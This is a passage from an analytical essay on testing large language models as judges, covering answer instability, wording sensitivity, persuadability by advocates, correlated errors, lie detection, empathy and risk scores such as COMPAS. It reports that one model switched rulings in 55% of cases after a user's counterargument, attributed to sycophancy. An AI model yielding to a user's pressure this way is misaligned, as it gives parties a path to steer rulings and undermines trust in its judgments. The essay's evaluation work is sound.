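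Assignment may not be perfectly random, but the gaps also appear among applicants from a single country. In one regional asylum office in the 2000s, some officers granted asylum to none of their Chinese applicants and others to as many as 68%. Experiments can rule out differences in case mix. In a 1981 American study, popularized by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein's book *Noise* (2021), 208 federal judges read the same 16 hypothetical cases and unanimously chose prison in only three.

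The most famous study of human inconsistency is weaker evidence, and the case against human consistency doesn't depend on it. Shai Danziger and colleagues (2011) examined 1,112 rulings by eight judges on Israeli parole boards. Prisoners won about 65% of the time at the start of a session and almost never at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. The study is poor evidence that hunger makes judges harsher, though many readers drew that conclusion. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard soon replied that the order of cases wasn't random. The boards tried to finish with one prison before each break, and prisoners without a lawyer, who won much less often, usually came last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they allowed for lawyers. Andreas Glöckner (2016) then showed by simulation that scheduling could produce much of the decline, because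 favourable rulings took longer and judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end their sessions with refusals.

*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) reports that GPT, Gemini and Claude sentenced two fictional offenders with significantly less disparity than 123 retired judges did. It also concludes that the models may be more accurate, because their sentences were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. But closeness to the average is evidence of accuracy only if the average is close to the right sentence. Suppose nine judges give 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 12 years, and a model always gives 9. The judges are on average 2.2 years from their mean of 8, and the model is only 1 year from it. If the right sentence is 5 years, however, the judges are off by 3.2 years on average, while the model is consistently 4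 years too harsh.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, tested whether models give the same answer each time they are asked the same legal question. They took 500 US federal appeals that three-judge panels had decided two to one. They had OpenAI's o1 model reduce each case to three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and change the names so that other models wouldn't recognise it. They then put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the temperature set to 0 to minimise randomness.

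| Model | Questions on which it named both parties as winner | Answers that agreed with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

They also gave 50 of the questions to o1 itself, whose temperature OpenAI fixes at 1. The model named both parties on 28% of them.

The middle column counts a question even if only one of the 20 answers differed. If a share s of runs names the usual winner, two runs will name different winners with probability

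2s(1 − s)

which is 9.5% for a question that splits 19 to 1 and 42% for one that splits 14 to 6. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 had many questions close to the 19 to 1 end, so a second run would often have confirmed the result of the first.

It is uncertain why the answers varied, because the models are proprietary. Computers round numbers slightly differently when they add them in a different order, and a company may send the same question to different machines. Either could change which word a model picks when two are almost equally likely, and that word then affects the rest of the answer.

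A legal expert compared opposite answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them; the model had just weighed the arguments differently. In one dispute about commercial speech, the legal test was whether a restriction was no more extensive than necessary, and a model might decide either way. Either opinion could do well in Volokh's contest, but the losing party could fairly complain that nothing in the law or the facts explains why this run counted. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme recall a Virginia judge, James Shull, who settled a child custody dispute by tossing a coin and was removed by the state's supreme court.

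Human judges had also split on these appeals, and the parties' chances presumably depended on which three judges they drew. But a court draws its panel only once, while anyone using a model can rerun it until the party they prefer wins and then delete the other drafts. A court would therefore have to log every run.

A court could also run each case 21 times and take the majority ruling. If the model favours one side 70% of the time, the majority would favour that side about 97% of the time. This makes the ruling more repeatable but not more correct, and it hides how close the question was. A court that uses voting should publish the split or send close cases to a human judge.

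### The same question in other words

Two people rarely describe a dispute in identical words, yet Choi (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges*, reports that models gave opposite answers to legal questions that meant the same thing. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) describes the experiment, which used five scenarios and 2,000 machine-written rewordings of each. The paper also reports that changing only a question's format could change a model's conclusion. Stein (2026) calls this a "reliability gap" and argues that LLMs are not yet fit for judges' chambers, because the results their supporters report are brittle and often arbitrary.

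Parties can also exploit sensitivity to wording, as Choi warns. A company that writes the question for an AI arbitrator could try a thousand versions in private and submit the one that wins most often. The court should therefore write the question itself, from a template it tested beforehand.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) argues that rigid scoring methods made models look more sensitive to wording than they are. When a question is reworded, a model may give the same answer in a form that the scoring software doesn't recognise. When another LLM scored the answers by their meaning, performance was far more consistent, and human checkers largely agreed with the scores. This is a good reason to distrust some general benchmarks, but the explanation is less convincing when the answer is just the name of the winning party, because the software has little to misread.

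### Four advocates and twenty judges

Even a model that ignores wording has to respond to argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) measured how much a model's rulings depend on who argues the case.

They used 15 split appeals, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both sides of every case. Twenty judge configurations (several were the same model with more or less reasoning) then decided cases in which two different advocates opposed each other. Since each advocate appeared at random on either side, a judge whom argument never moved should have let each win about half the time. For a pair of advocates, Suttle and Lillis define persuadability as

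p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of cases they argued against each other. If one wins 75 cases out of 100, p is 50/200, or 0.25. Adding 0.5 gives back the better advocate's win rate.

Every judge configuration could be persuaded to some extent. Averaged over all pairs of advocates, the stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of the time. In the most unequal pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won 63% to over 90% of the time.

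A low score can mean that the judge formed its own view of the case or that it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Suttle and Lillis ran two more tests to find out which. In one, they swapped the order of the parties and their arguments. In the other, the model first decided the case without any arguments, and they then gave it only GPT-5.1's argument for the opposite side. The table shows some of the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Gemini 3 Pro in the last two columns because Google had withdrawn the older model.

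| Judge | Stronger advocate's wins, most unequal pair | Winner changed when the order changed | Winner changed after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro / 3.1 Pro, more reasoning | 67% | 11% | 7% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-chat | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| GPT-5-nano, minimal reasoning | 63% | 58% | 82% |

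GPT-5-nano seems the hardest to sway in the first column, but it named a different winner more than half the time when the parties swapped places, so it was mostly failing to weigh the arguments. Gemini had a similar score but ruled much more consistently, which suggests that it was relying on its own analysis.

A model may change its answer even when the order of the arguments stays the same, so the order figures may partly reflect this variation. Suttle and Lillis compared them with how often each model gave its usual answer when it saw no arguments, which was 92% of the time for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 97% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. By the formula for two runs, Gemini would give different answers in 8% of cases if the variation was concentrated in a few disputes and 15% if it was spread evenly. Its 11% may therefore have nothing to do with order. Claude would give different answers in only 3% to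 6% of cases, so its 18% is much harder to explain by such variation. A cleaner comparison would rerun the same arguments in the same order.

The table leaves out that Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 55% of cases, instead of 11%, when the conversation included its own earlier decision followed by a user's argument for the other side. Suttle and Lillis attribute this to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with the user, which can result from training a model to be helpful. Courts already forbid either party to discuss the case privately with the judge, and they should be at least as strict about letting one party comment on a model's draft.

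### Which arguments worked

Suttle and Lillis sorted the arguments into four types: the text of the law, its purpose, its place in the legal system, and precedent. Submissions that relied mainly on text did best and those that relied mainly on purpose did worst, with odds of winning about a third lower. Opening with a precedent helped with most judges but hurt with Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 with medium reasoning. Making more arguments helped with all four Qwen configurations, while Gemini 3 Pro favoured the advocate who made fewer.

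This result is not a sound basis for a lawyer's strategy. Advocates may turn to arguments about purpose when the text is against them, in which case their weak position explains both why they made the argument and why they lost. In addition, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labeled the main argument in each case, and its label matched the researchers' own in only half of the cases they checked.

Suttle and Lillis offer better evidence that content mattered as well as style. They set two copies of the same advocate against each other and gave one of them a summary of the arguments from the real case. The informed copy won more often in all eight comparisons, though usually by a small margin (its win rates ranged from 51% to 68%). Comparisons by human readers were less informative. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on the better one in only 100. The judge models ranked GPT-5.1 highest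 and GPT-4o lowest. Both graduates also ranked GPT-5.1 highest, but neither ranked GPT-4o lowest. The models apparently responded to something in GPT-4o's arguments that the graduates didn't notice or didn't mind.

### A better argument or a better lawyer

A judge should be open to persuasion, because a party may know something the judge has missed, and the right to a hearing is worth little if nothing said there can change the judge's mind. In the builder's case, the homeowner might point out that her text message thanking the builder for "sorting the floor" mentions no price. A judge who had taken the message as proof that she agreed to the extra £800 should then reconsider. But the judge shouldn't rule for the builder just because his lawyer writes more elegantly.

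An examiner can separate the two by varying them independently. Lawyers prepare four versions of the homeowner's case, with the builder's case unchanged, and the system decides each version 100 times. The numbers here are invented:

| Homeowner's submission | Point about the price missing | Point about the price included |
|---|---|---|
| Her own plain letter | wins 30 | wins 60 |
| A polished legal brief | wins 45 | wins 75 |

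Adding the point gains her 30 wins whether the writing is plain or polished, as it should if the point is good. Polishing the writing gains her 15 wins whether or not she includes the point. She could get those 15 wins by hiring a better writer, so with a system fit to judge, the gain from polish should be close to zero.

A judge that passed this test by responding only to content would still favour the party who could afford better lawyers, because those lawyers also find better points. The court could reduce this advantage by giving both parties the same AI system to help them prepare, or by having the judging system list points that neither side raised and ask both to comment.

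How much an advocate's skill can acceptably sway a model depends partly on how much it sways human judges, and nobody knows that for these cases. Suttle and Lillis didn't test any human judges, and say that this should come next. If the stronger advocate wins 75% of close cases before human judges, a model that rules for that advocate in 67% of them would be an improvement.

### What has improved in newer models

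The strongest models have become very stable on questions with a fairly definite answer, as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro were in the car accident experiment (GPT-5 even at a temperature of 1). Posner and Saran found that changing GPT-5's instructions made no difference, and they treat this as a reply to Choi. The reply is only partial, because they changed the instructions once and left the rest of the file alone, whereas Choi's experiment used thousands of rewordings.

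Models still vary in their answers to contested questions. On the split appeals, without any arguments, the large models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave their usual answer between 89% and 97% of the time, while the worst of the small models did so 71% of the time. More reasoning made the large commercial models slightly harder to sway in five of six comparisons. These results use a different measure from Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's, so we can't tell from them how much of the old instability has gone. They do suggest that a court using a small model to save money could get much less stable rulings.

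### Ten thousand claims and one judge

Stability is only useful if the rulings are good. Suppose 100 judges each decide 100 claims about building work, and each gets 10% of them wrong for reasons unrelated to the other judges' mistakes. Together they make 1,000 mistakes. One AI judge with a 5% error rate would make 500 on the same 10,000 claims, which looks like a clear improvement.

Suppose that 500 of the claimants paid in cash and have only handwritten receipts, and that the model always treats such receipts as worthless. Its 500 mistakes could then all be in these claimants' cases. The human judges would have wrongly ruled against about 50 of them, but the model wrongly rules against all 500. A cash payer's risk of wrongly losing rises from 10% to 100%, while everyone else's falls to zero.

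The mistakes would also be harder to notice. With human judges, a lawyer whose client lost over a handwritten receipt could point to other judges who accept such receipts. With the model, there are no other judges to point to, and its perfect consistency makes the rule look settled. An audit of 200 random rulings would include about ten cash payers, all wrongly decided. The resulting 5% error rate would look respectable unless the auditor sorted the mistakes by type of claimant. Peluso Lopes warns that AI can magnify an error in a way that a single human judge cannot.

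Appeals to a larger panel help only if its members make different mistakes. Three independent judges who each err 10% of the time will outvote the truth with probability

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 280 times in 10,000 claims. Three copies of the model would still make all 500 mistakes. Human errors aren't fully independent either, as the South Dakota judges' shared mistake about the parties' homes showed.

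Buying three different models may not solve the problem. In Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's experiment, the models agreed with each other 70% to 79% of the time, but with the courts only about half the time. If their disagreements with the courts had been unrelated, they would have agreed with each other only about half the time too. They may have learned from similar texts, or o1's summaries may have tilted the questions one way. Choi, however, found almost no correlation between models on questions of interpretation (r = 0.051, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). That would make a second model a more independent check, but it would also mean that the outcome of a case depends on which supplier's model is used.

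A shared error is at least much easier to correct than the separate bad habits of a hundred judges. The court can fix it everywhere at once and reopen the 500 claims, but only if someone looks for the error and finds it.

### A test protocol

The court can reuse the clear and contested files from its earlier tests. Where possible, a sample of its judges should take the same tests for comparison.

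1. Repeat each file without changing anything, using the settings that the court will use in real cases. If the system gives a different answer in a share q of runs, n runs will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ. Twenty runs have a 64% chance of exposing an answer that appears 5% of the time, and 60 runs have a 95% chance. In a clear case, any change of winner is a failure. In a contested one, the court should decide beforehand how large a split sends the case to a human.
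2. Reword the instructions and the parties' submissions, and have lawyers confirm that the meaning is the same. Ask both whether the leak is a slight defect and whether it is more than slight. Compare the changes with those from plain repetition, so as not to blame the wording for ordinary variation.
3. Swap the order of the parties, again with repeated runs in each order. If the winner depends on who comes first, the system shouldn't decide that case.
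4. Vary the quality of the advocates, with the same legal points in plain and polished form, and then with a point added or removed. Include some bad points in good prose.
5. Sort the errors by type of claimant and by legal issue, and check whether a second model makes the same ones. Someone should also read a sample of complete rulings, because Suttle and Lillis noticed that the winner named on the last line sometimes contradicted the reasoning above it.
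6. Run everything again before any change of model or instructions, and at intervals even if the supplier announces no change. Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges* describes research by Carissa Chen, who sent more than 800,000 queries to 16 models and found that the same model may answer differently months later. The contract should let the court keep a fixed version for as long as cases decided by it are open to appeal.

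## Ask whether it can find facts and understand people

A system could pass every test so far without questioning a witness. The war crimes and car accident experiments, for example, started from settled facts, which trial judges rarely have. In the dispute over the bathroom floor, who pays the extra £800 will probably depend on what the builder and the homeowner said on the doorstep.

### What an agreed file leaves out

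Each question a judge asks depends on the answer before it. The judge might ask the homeowner how she reacted when the builder showed her the rot, and she might say she told him to do whatever he had to. Neither party had put this in writing, and it changes the case, but the judge still needs to know whether anyone mentioned money.

The judge also has to notice what is missing from the evidence. Perhaps the builder photographed every stage of the job except the rotten floor. He may have a good reason, such as a flat phone battery, but he can't give it unless somebody asks. A system that only summarises the documents it has may not detect that a photograph is missing.

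Credibility covers more than lying. The homeowner may sincerely remember a conversation in which nobody named a price, and be wrong.

Finally, the judge must decide whether the proof is sufficient. In most common-law countries, a builder who claims money has to show that his account is more likely than not to be true, while a prosecutor has to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Statistical probability alone may not be enough. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. If the organisers sue one spectator at random, the odds are 501 to 499 that he sneaked in, yet few people think he should lose, because none of the evidence is about him in particular. A model trained on thousands of disputes could make a similar mistake if it learned that customers who withhold payment usually lack a good reason, and counted that against a homeowner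 who had one.

### A difference in kind

Elisabeth Paar, a legal scholar at the University of Graz, argued in 2026 that fact-finding needs social skills and a comprehension of language that AI lacks in kind and not merely in degree. (Paar makes a parallel argument about giving reasons.) A judge first takes evidence, by talking to witnesses and looking at objects, and then assesses it. Assessing it requires a working model of the real world, which includes the laws of nature and also life experience. Paar accepts that AI can sort thousands of documents and flag possible inconsistencies, and even that it seems structurally capable of questioning a witness. The objection is that it would do these things without understanding them:

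1. To find facts, a judge has to understand what people say and interpret how they say it.
2. Language models learn statistical patterns in text, without any experience of the world that the text describes.
3. They have no feelings either, and nobody can really understand human feelings without having had some.
4. More data and computing power would supply neither the experience nor the feelings.
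5. So no amount of improvement will turn such a system into a judge of fact.

No accepted test can settle whether a model understands anything. But questions of fact, unlike contested points of law, have definite answers. For example, the homeowner either agreed to the £800 or she didn't. An examiner can therefore stage disputes in which the truth is known. A system without understanding should get more of them wrong than one with it, and if it doesn't, the lack matters less for fact-finding than Paar thinks.

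Several of Paar's supporting claims are about performance. Paar expects AI to apply average solutions to unusual cases, misjudge whether an account is plausible, and miss faults in the logic of an expert's report. An examiner can test for all of these mistakes, and newer models may make fewer of them. Paar also cites a notice that ChatGPT knew little about events after 2021, which is out of date because current models can search for later events.

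### What demeanour is worth

The third premise matters most when a judge watches a witness. Paar regards nonverbal cues as pivotal to credibility. *Misconceptions About Nonverbal Cues to Deception* explains that several jurisdictions let judges consider a witness's demeanour but generally prohibit expert evidence on credibility. Canada's Supreme Court held that credibility was "well within the experience of judges and juries".

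Decades of experiments suggest that people are poor at telling from someone's manner whether they are lying. *Research on Non-verbal Signs of Lies and Deceit* (Brennen and Magnussen, 2020) reviews studies in which people watched or listened to others and judged who was lying. Across more than 25,000 judgements, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Police investigators and psychiatrists did no better than anyone else. Averted eyes, fidgeting and restless feet, which people commonly look for, do not reliably indicate a lie. Neither do micro-expressions, the very brief facial movements that many commercial courses teach people to spot.

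Watching for nervousness can even make people worse at detecting deception. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes an experiment in which observers trying to pick out smugglers reported paying attention to nervous behaviour and were right only 39.2% of the time. The smugglers had seemed less nervous than the innocent travellers.

Brennen and Magnussen also report that whether people believe a speaker depends more on the speaker than on who is judging. Some people seem honest whether or not they are lying, and others seem shifty when they tell the truth. A judge who relies on demeanour may therefore keep believing the same sort of witness and think experience supports doing so, since judges rarely learn afterwards who lied. Brennen and Magnussen recommend that courts disregard behavioural signals altogether.

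These results considerably weaken one part of Paar's objection, that an AI system can't read a witness's face, because human judges mostly lack that skill too. Paar acknowledges that people read emotions badly, but replies that this doesn't help the case for AI, because nobody can check whether the software got it right without an objective record of what the witness felt.

That reply is a good reason not to buy emotion recognition software. Such systems record a face or voice, classify its features under a list of basic emotions, and infer how the person feels. That inference is unreliable. Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues concluded in a 2019 review that people often don't scowl when they are angry, and scowl for other reasons, such as concentrating. Intonation also varies between cultures. Even if the software identified a feeling correctly, the court would still have to judge whether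 the person was truthful, and the feeling is uncertain evidence of that. A homeowner who has never been in court may well be frightened, and a judge could mistake her fear for a sign that she is lying.

### AI systems as lie detectors

In *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, Markowitz and Levine (2026) found that four LLMs, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, detected lies from words about as accurately as people do. They gave the models 700 true or false statements from five published datasets, including hotel reviews, denials of cheating and testimony from real trials. Each model judged every statement with and without access to the main writings on seven theories of deception. The models were right 54.6% of the time without the theories and 54.5% with them.

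The theories did change how often the models believed people. When given texts on the "verifiability approach", which is based on the idea that honest people offer details others could check, the models accepted 32% of statements as true. When given texts on truth-default theory, the idea that most people are honest most of the time, they accepted 88%. A court administrator could add a few background documents to a system and nearly triple the number of witnesses it believes, without making it more accurate. In an asylum case with no evidence except the applicant's word, the choice of documents might decide the outcome.

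Software built to detect lies does better. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 models and put their accuracy at 74.4%. Human coders who score statements for features such as detail reach about 70%. LLMs did no better than much simpler statistical models. Much of the research also differs from what a court deals with, since 42% of the reports concerned fake reviews and only 12% used statements that someone could verify.

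Suppose a court used a detector that was right 74.4% of the time about liars and honest people alike, and suppose that one witness in ten lies. The share of flagged witnesses who are really lying would be

(0.1 × 0.744) / (0.1 × 0.744 + 0.9 × 0.256) = 0.24

so about three in four of the people it accused would be honest.

Some results from trials look much better. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports that a model using video and sound correctly judged whether the speaker was lying in 87.8% of clips from real trials. But researchers usually can't know who lied in a trial, and Loconte and colleagues point out that they may infer it from the court's decision. A model trained on such labels may learn whom courts believe, because honest people the court disbelieved would be labelled as liars. The *DecepGPT* model averaged only 60% accuracy when its developers trained it on two other collections and tested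 it on a third. Results on trial data also vary widely between models. In *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026), scores on one set of 121 statements ranged from 14 to 85 out of 100.

General models that watch video can be badly biased too. Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, describes twelve experiments by Markowitz and Levine with recordings of people. In one, the AI judges identified 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truths. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, tended to disbelieve people in recordings of interrogations and to believe them when they talked about their friends. It is a small, old model, but a courtroom is more like an interrogation than a chat about friends, so a court should check newer models for the same bias. *Can MLLMs Read the Room?* (2025) found that models given video of group conversations were far more advanced than older lie detectors but still struggled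 to tell true claims from false ones.

An LLM may still be able to find facts. Markowitz and Levine note that the two best ways to catch a lie, evidence and confessions, were unavailable in their experiment, but judges usually have some evidence. The builder's phone might show that he was forty miles away when he says he was on the doorstep, and an LLM that can compare every date in two hundred pages has an advantage in finding that discrepancy.

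### Asking the next question

*Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) argues that nobody can always tell from the documents alone whether a witness is credible or an event was physically possible. The argument relies partly on demeanour, but it holds without that part. For example, the quickest way to find out whether a shower floor slopes away from the drain is to pour a bucket of water on it. An AI system can't do that, but it could order an inspection if it realised it needed one.

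Current voice models can hold a spoken conversation and respond to what a person has just said, so they can do the outward part of questioning someone. The lie detection experiments didn't test how well models question people, because the models judged finished texts and recordings and couldn't ask the speakers anything. *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It simulated entire criminal trials with LLMs in the main roles, and reports that they outperformed real participants in many respects. But the defendants were simulated too, and real defendants may be drunk, illiterate or terrified of a co-defendant.

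Simulated witnesses could still be useful to an examiner. In *Reading Between The Lines* (2026), a practising lawyer compared simulated exchanges with real ones from depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses before trial. The lawyer found the simulated exchange more plausible 30% of the time and the real one 20%, and had no preference in the rest. An evaluator who knew the system well could apparently still tell them apart. This is a reason to be wary of testimony that merely sounds right, since a party can now produce it easily.

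To test whether an AI system can draw facts out of people, an examiner can give a simulated witness a true story and a reason to hide part of it, then count how often the system's questions reveal the hidden part. Human judges question the same witness for comparison. Because a simulated witness may reveal the hidden part too easily, the examiner should repeat the test with actors. To test whether the system notices missing evidence in a building dispute, the examiner can remove a photograph that any builder would have taken and check whether the system asks for it.

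### Fear, need, temptation and remorse

A judge who has found every fact correctly may still have to understand the person involved. Suppose a courier admits carrying drugs but says that a gang threatened her son. Under English law, her defence depends partly on whether a sober person of reasonable firmness might have given in as she did. On one view, a judge decides this by imagining the threat and noticing his own reaction. On that view, an AI that has never been afraid has no such reaction and can only report how frightened people usually behave. The same argument applies to need when a tenant steals food, to temptation when a clerk takes cash from an open till, and to remorse at sentencing.

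Paar draws here on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued in 1974 that we can't learn what it is like to be a bat by studying its brain and behaviour. Paar applies this argument to machines and people. Even if that is right, courts usually need to know what a threat could make a reasonable person do, which an outsider can learn without knowing what fear is like.

Judges and jurors can sometimes understand people only by distrusting their own reactions. In 1990 the Supreme Court of Canada heard the case of Angelique Lavallee, who had shot a violent partner as he left her room. The court held that the jury could hear a psychiatrist explain why women often stay in such relationships, because ordinary intuition was likely to mislead jurors. Many people imagine themselves in that situation and conclude that they would have left. Testimony could teach judges and jurors about violence they had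 never lived with. An LLM is trained on a great deal of testimony, including memoirs, letters and court transcripts. But that record leaves out people who never wrote anything down and were never asked about their lives, so the training data may contain the least information about some of the people who appear in court most often.

Human judges often lack the relevant experience too. Few have stolen food or fled a country. But having the experience doesn't guarantee sympathy. Rachel Ruttan and colleagues found in 2015 that people who had once been unemployed felt less compassion for an unemployed man who turned to selling drugs than people who had never been unemployed did. They had coped with unemployment themselves and seem to have thought that he should too.

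Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, argued in *The Daily Telegraph* in June 2026 that empathy matters in judging. According to Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he wrote that AI cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies", and that "impression as well as moral and emotional response are important" in judging. He also predicted that people would accept defeat less readily from a machine, a claim that surveys could test.

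Impression is the weakest item on his list because people are bad at telling liars from honest witnesses. Moral response is a stronger one. A judge who feels the pressure behind the courier's choice may see that the usual sentence would be cruel and look for a lawful way to avoid it. But judges may also feel empathy for some people and not others. The judges in the war crimes experiment were kinder to the likeable defendant even though his likeability had nothing to do with his guilt.

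A machine that imitates human jurors may also imitate their biases. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) reports that simulated jurors formed early impressions that were hard to shift, and that ideology or affinity with the defendant drove their decisions. A court that wants an empathetic system would therefore have to test which people it shows empathy to.

### A judge who could be the defendant

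The American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson expect machines to outgrow the errors that now justify keeping humans involved. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue from democratic equality that humans should stay involved even then. They think those who make decisions should be vulnerable to decisions of the same kind, so that judge and judged could in principle change places. Courts will be ready for robot judges, they add, when there are robot defendants. A human juror who convicts someone of theft knows that another jury could one day try her, which makes the verdict a form of self-government in which citizens judge one another.

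Bennett Moses worried about judges who don't live under the law partly because they might rule arbitrarily. The role-reversibility objection doesn't depend on that risk, so it would count even against an AI judge that never made a mistake.

The argument is strongest for juries, whose members come from the same public as the defendant. It is weaker for career judges, who rule on deportations they could never face. It hardly applies to a dispute between two companies, because a human judge, like an AI, could never be in a company's position.

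*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves other purposes. Human judges may need it, but a society with AI judges might achieve those purposes in another way. If the purpose is restraint, for instance, audits and appeals might provide it. The reply is weaker if the purpose is to have citizens judged by fellow citizens, since auditing an AI doesn't make it a citizen.

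In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) later argued that role-reversibility encourages mercy, that a humane legal system depends on it, and that nobody could automate it even in principle. One of their sources is the Roman philosopher Seneca, who reminded the young emperor Nero in *On Mercy* that we have all done wrong. The example fits their argument awkwardly, because Seneca was asking for mercy from a man whom no court could try. But Nero later ordered Seneca's death, so the example is also weak support for judges who can't change places with the accused.

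The claim that mercy can't be automated is plausible if mercy has to be a gift. If a formula takes two years off the sentence of every first offender with small children, a defendant who meets the conditions can demand the reduction, so it is an ordinary rule. Many defendants would prefer such a rule because they would know what to expect, and a mother whom the judge disliked would get the same two years. The formula wouldn't help a defendant whose reason for leniency nobody had thought of. An LLM could recognise such a reason and recommend a lighter sentence, but on Henderson and Brennan-Marquez's view this wouldn't be mercy, because it wouldn't be granted by someone with a stake in human weakness.

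### Where these objections apply

Few disputes depend on both credibility and mercy, and many depend on neither:

| Dispute | Main evidence | Role of credibility | Role of mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for a delayed flight | Ticket and airport records | Small | None |
| Meaning of a clause in a supply contract | The contract and emails | Usually small | None |
| Extra work agreed on a doorstep | Two recollections | Large | Small |
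| Asylum | The applicant's own account | Often decisive | Small in law, though the stakes are extreme |
| Sentence after a guilty plea | Criminal record, reports, signs of remorse | Moderate | Large |
| Taking a child into care | Reports and the parents' evidence | Large | Large |

The amount at stake is a poor guide to where a dispute falls in these columns. Michael Smith's *No judicial drones* reports on interviews with twelve British judges, one of whom contrasted a "cheap and cheerful" AI tool for a £500 dispute over a second-hand car with a decision to imprison someone or take away their children. That contrast is sensible about how much harm a mistake does. But the car dispute may depend entirely on what the seller said about the gearbox, while a £50 million contract claim may depend on three emails. The small claim is then harder for a system that can't question people well, even if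 a mistake in it would do less harm.

A single case can also contain both kinds of issue. An AI system might calculate the cost of repairing the builder's floor from two estimates while a human judge hears what the parties say about the doorstep. Kralik, a retired Los Angeles judge, insists in *The thinking judge cannot be automated* (2026) that judges who use AI must still read the key evidence and evaluate credibility personally. To do that here, the judge would have to hear the builder and the homeowner before seeing any summary that calls one of them evasive.

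Limiting parties to documents, as some arbitrations do, doesn't remove the problem either, because people can lie in a written statement too. Not seeing the witness's face matters little, but the rule also removes the chance to ask follow-up questions.

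## Decide what fairness requires and who sets the measure

A judge who sets bail has to predict what the defendant will do if released, and asking more questions can't settle that. Many American courts use risk scores to help with the prediction. These scores are the clearest test of the claim that computation can't capture fairness, because the people who disagree about them have expressed their disagreement in exact numbers.

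A risk score estimates how likely someone is to do something unwanted after release, such as committing a crime or missing a court date. Developers study past defendants' records to find which facts were associated with these outcomes, then give each fact a weight. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which dozens of jurisdictions use, needs only a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. It rates the risk of a new crime and of a missed court date from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence (Imai, Shin and colleagues, *Triage Score*, 2026). Each jurisdiction uses its own formula to turn the ratings into a recommendation, such as release without cash bail.

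### Eric Loomis's sentence

COMPAS is a commercial risk score from 1 to 10, based on the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Its use in sentencing led to a much-discussed Wisconsin Supreme Court decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its risk scales. The sentencing judge mentioned this when refusing probation, and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

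Loomis argued that the score had denied him due process in three ways. First, its maker, Northpointe, kept the weights secret, so he couldn't check that the judge had accurate information. The court answered that he could check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that other facts made the score wrong. That answer seems weak, because Loomis could confirm that he had been arrested twelve times but couldn't check whether the score gave those arrests too much weight.

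Second, he said that he had a right to an individual sentence, but COMPAS compares a defendant with a group. The court agreed that this would be a problem if the score decided the sentence, but accepted the score as one factor among several.

Loomis's third objection was that COMPAS took his sex into account. The court replied that men and women reoffend at different rates, so a score that ignored sex would misjudge both. It added that Loomis hadn't shown that the judge relied on his sex, and that he hadn't claimed a breach of equal protection. The argument from accuracy would also let a score use race wherever race improved the predictions, which few people would accept. A court that allows sex but forbids race needs some basis other than accuracy for deciding which traits may count against a person.

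The court let judges use COMPAS to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to help assess whether someone could live safely under supervision, and to set the terms of that supervision. It forbade them to use it to decide whether to imprison someone, or for how long. These limits are hard to apply together, because diverting a borderline offender on account of his low score *is* deciding whether to imprison him. Judges also have to give independent reasons for the sentence, and any report with a COMPAS score has to warn them that:

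- the company has kept secret how it weighs the factors;
- the score can identify high-risk groups, but not a particular high-risk individual;
- some studies have raised the question of whether it rates too many minority offenders as high-risk;
- it compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet checked it on Wisconsin's population;
- its makers didn't develop it for sentencing.

Loomis lost his challenge to the use of a risk score in his sentencing, partly because the judge had given the score "little or no weight". The warnings that the court required for such scores are sensible, but a judge who reads that a score may be unfair to minorities still doesn't know whether to treat a 7 as a 6 or ignore it.

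### Two true descriptions of COMPAS

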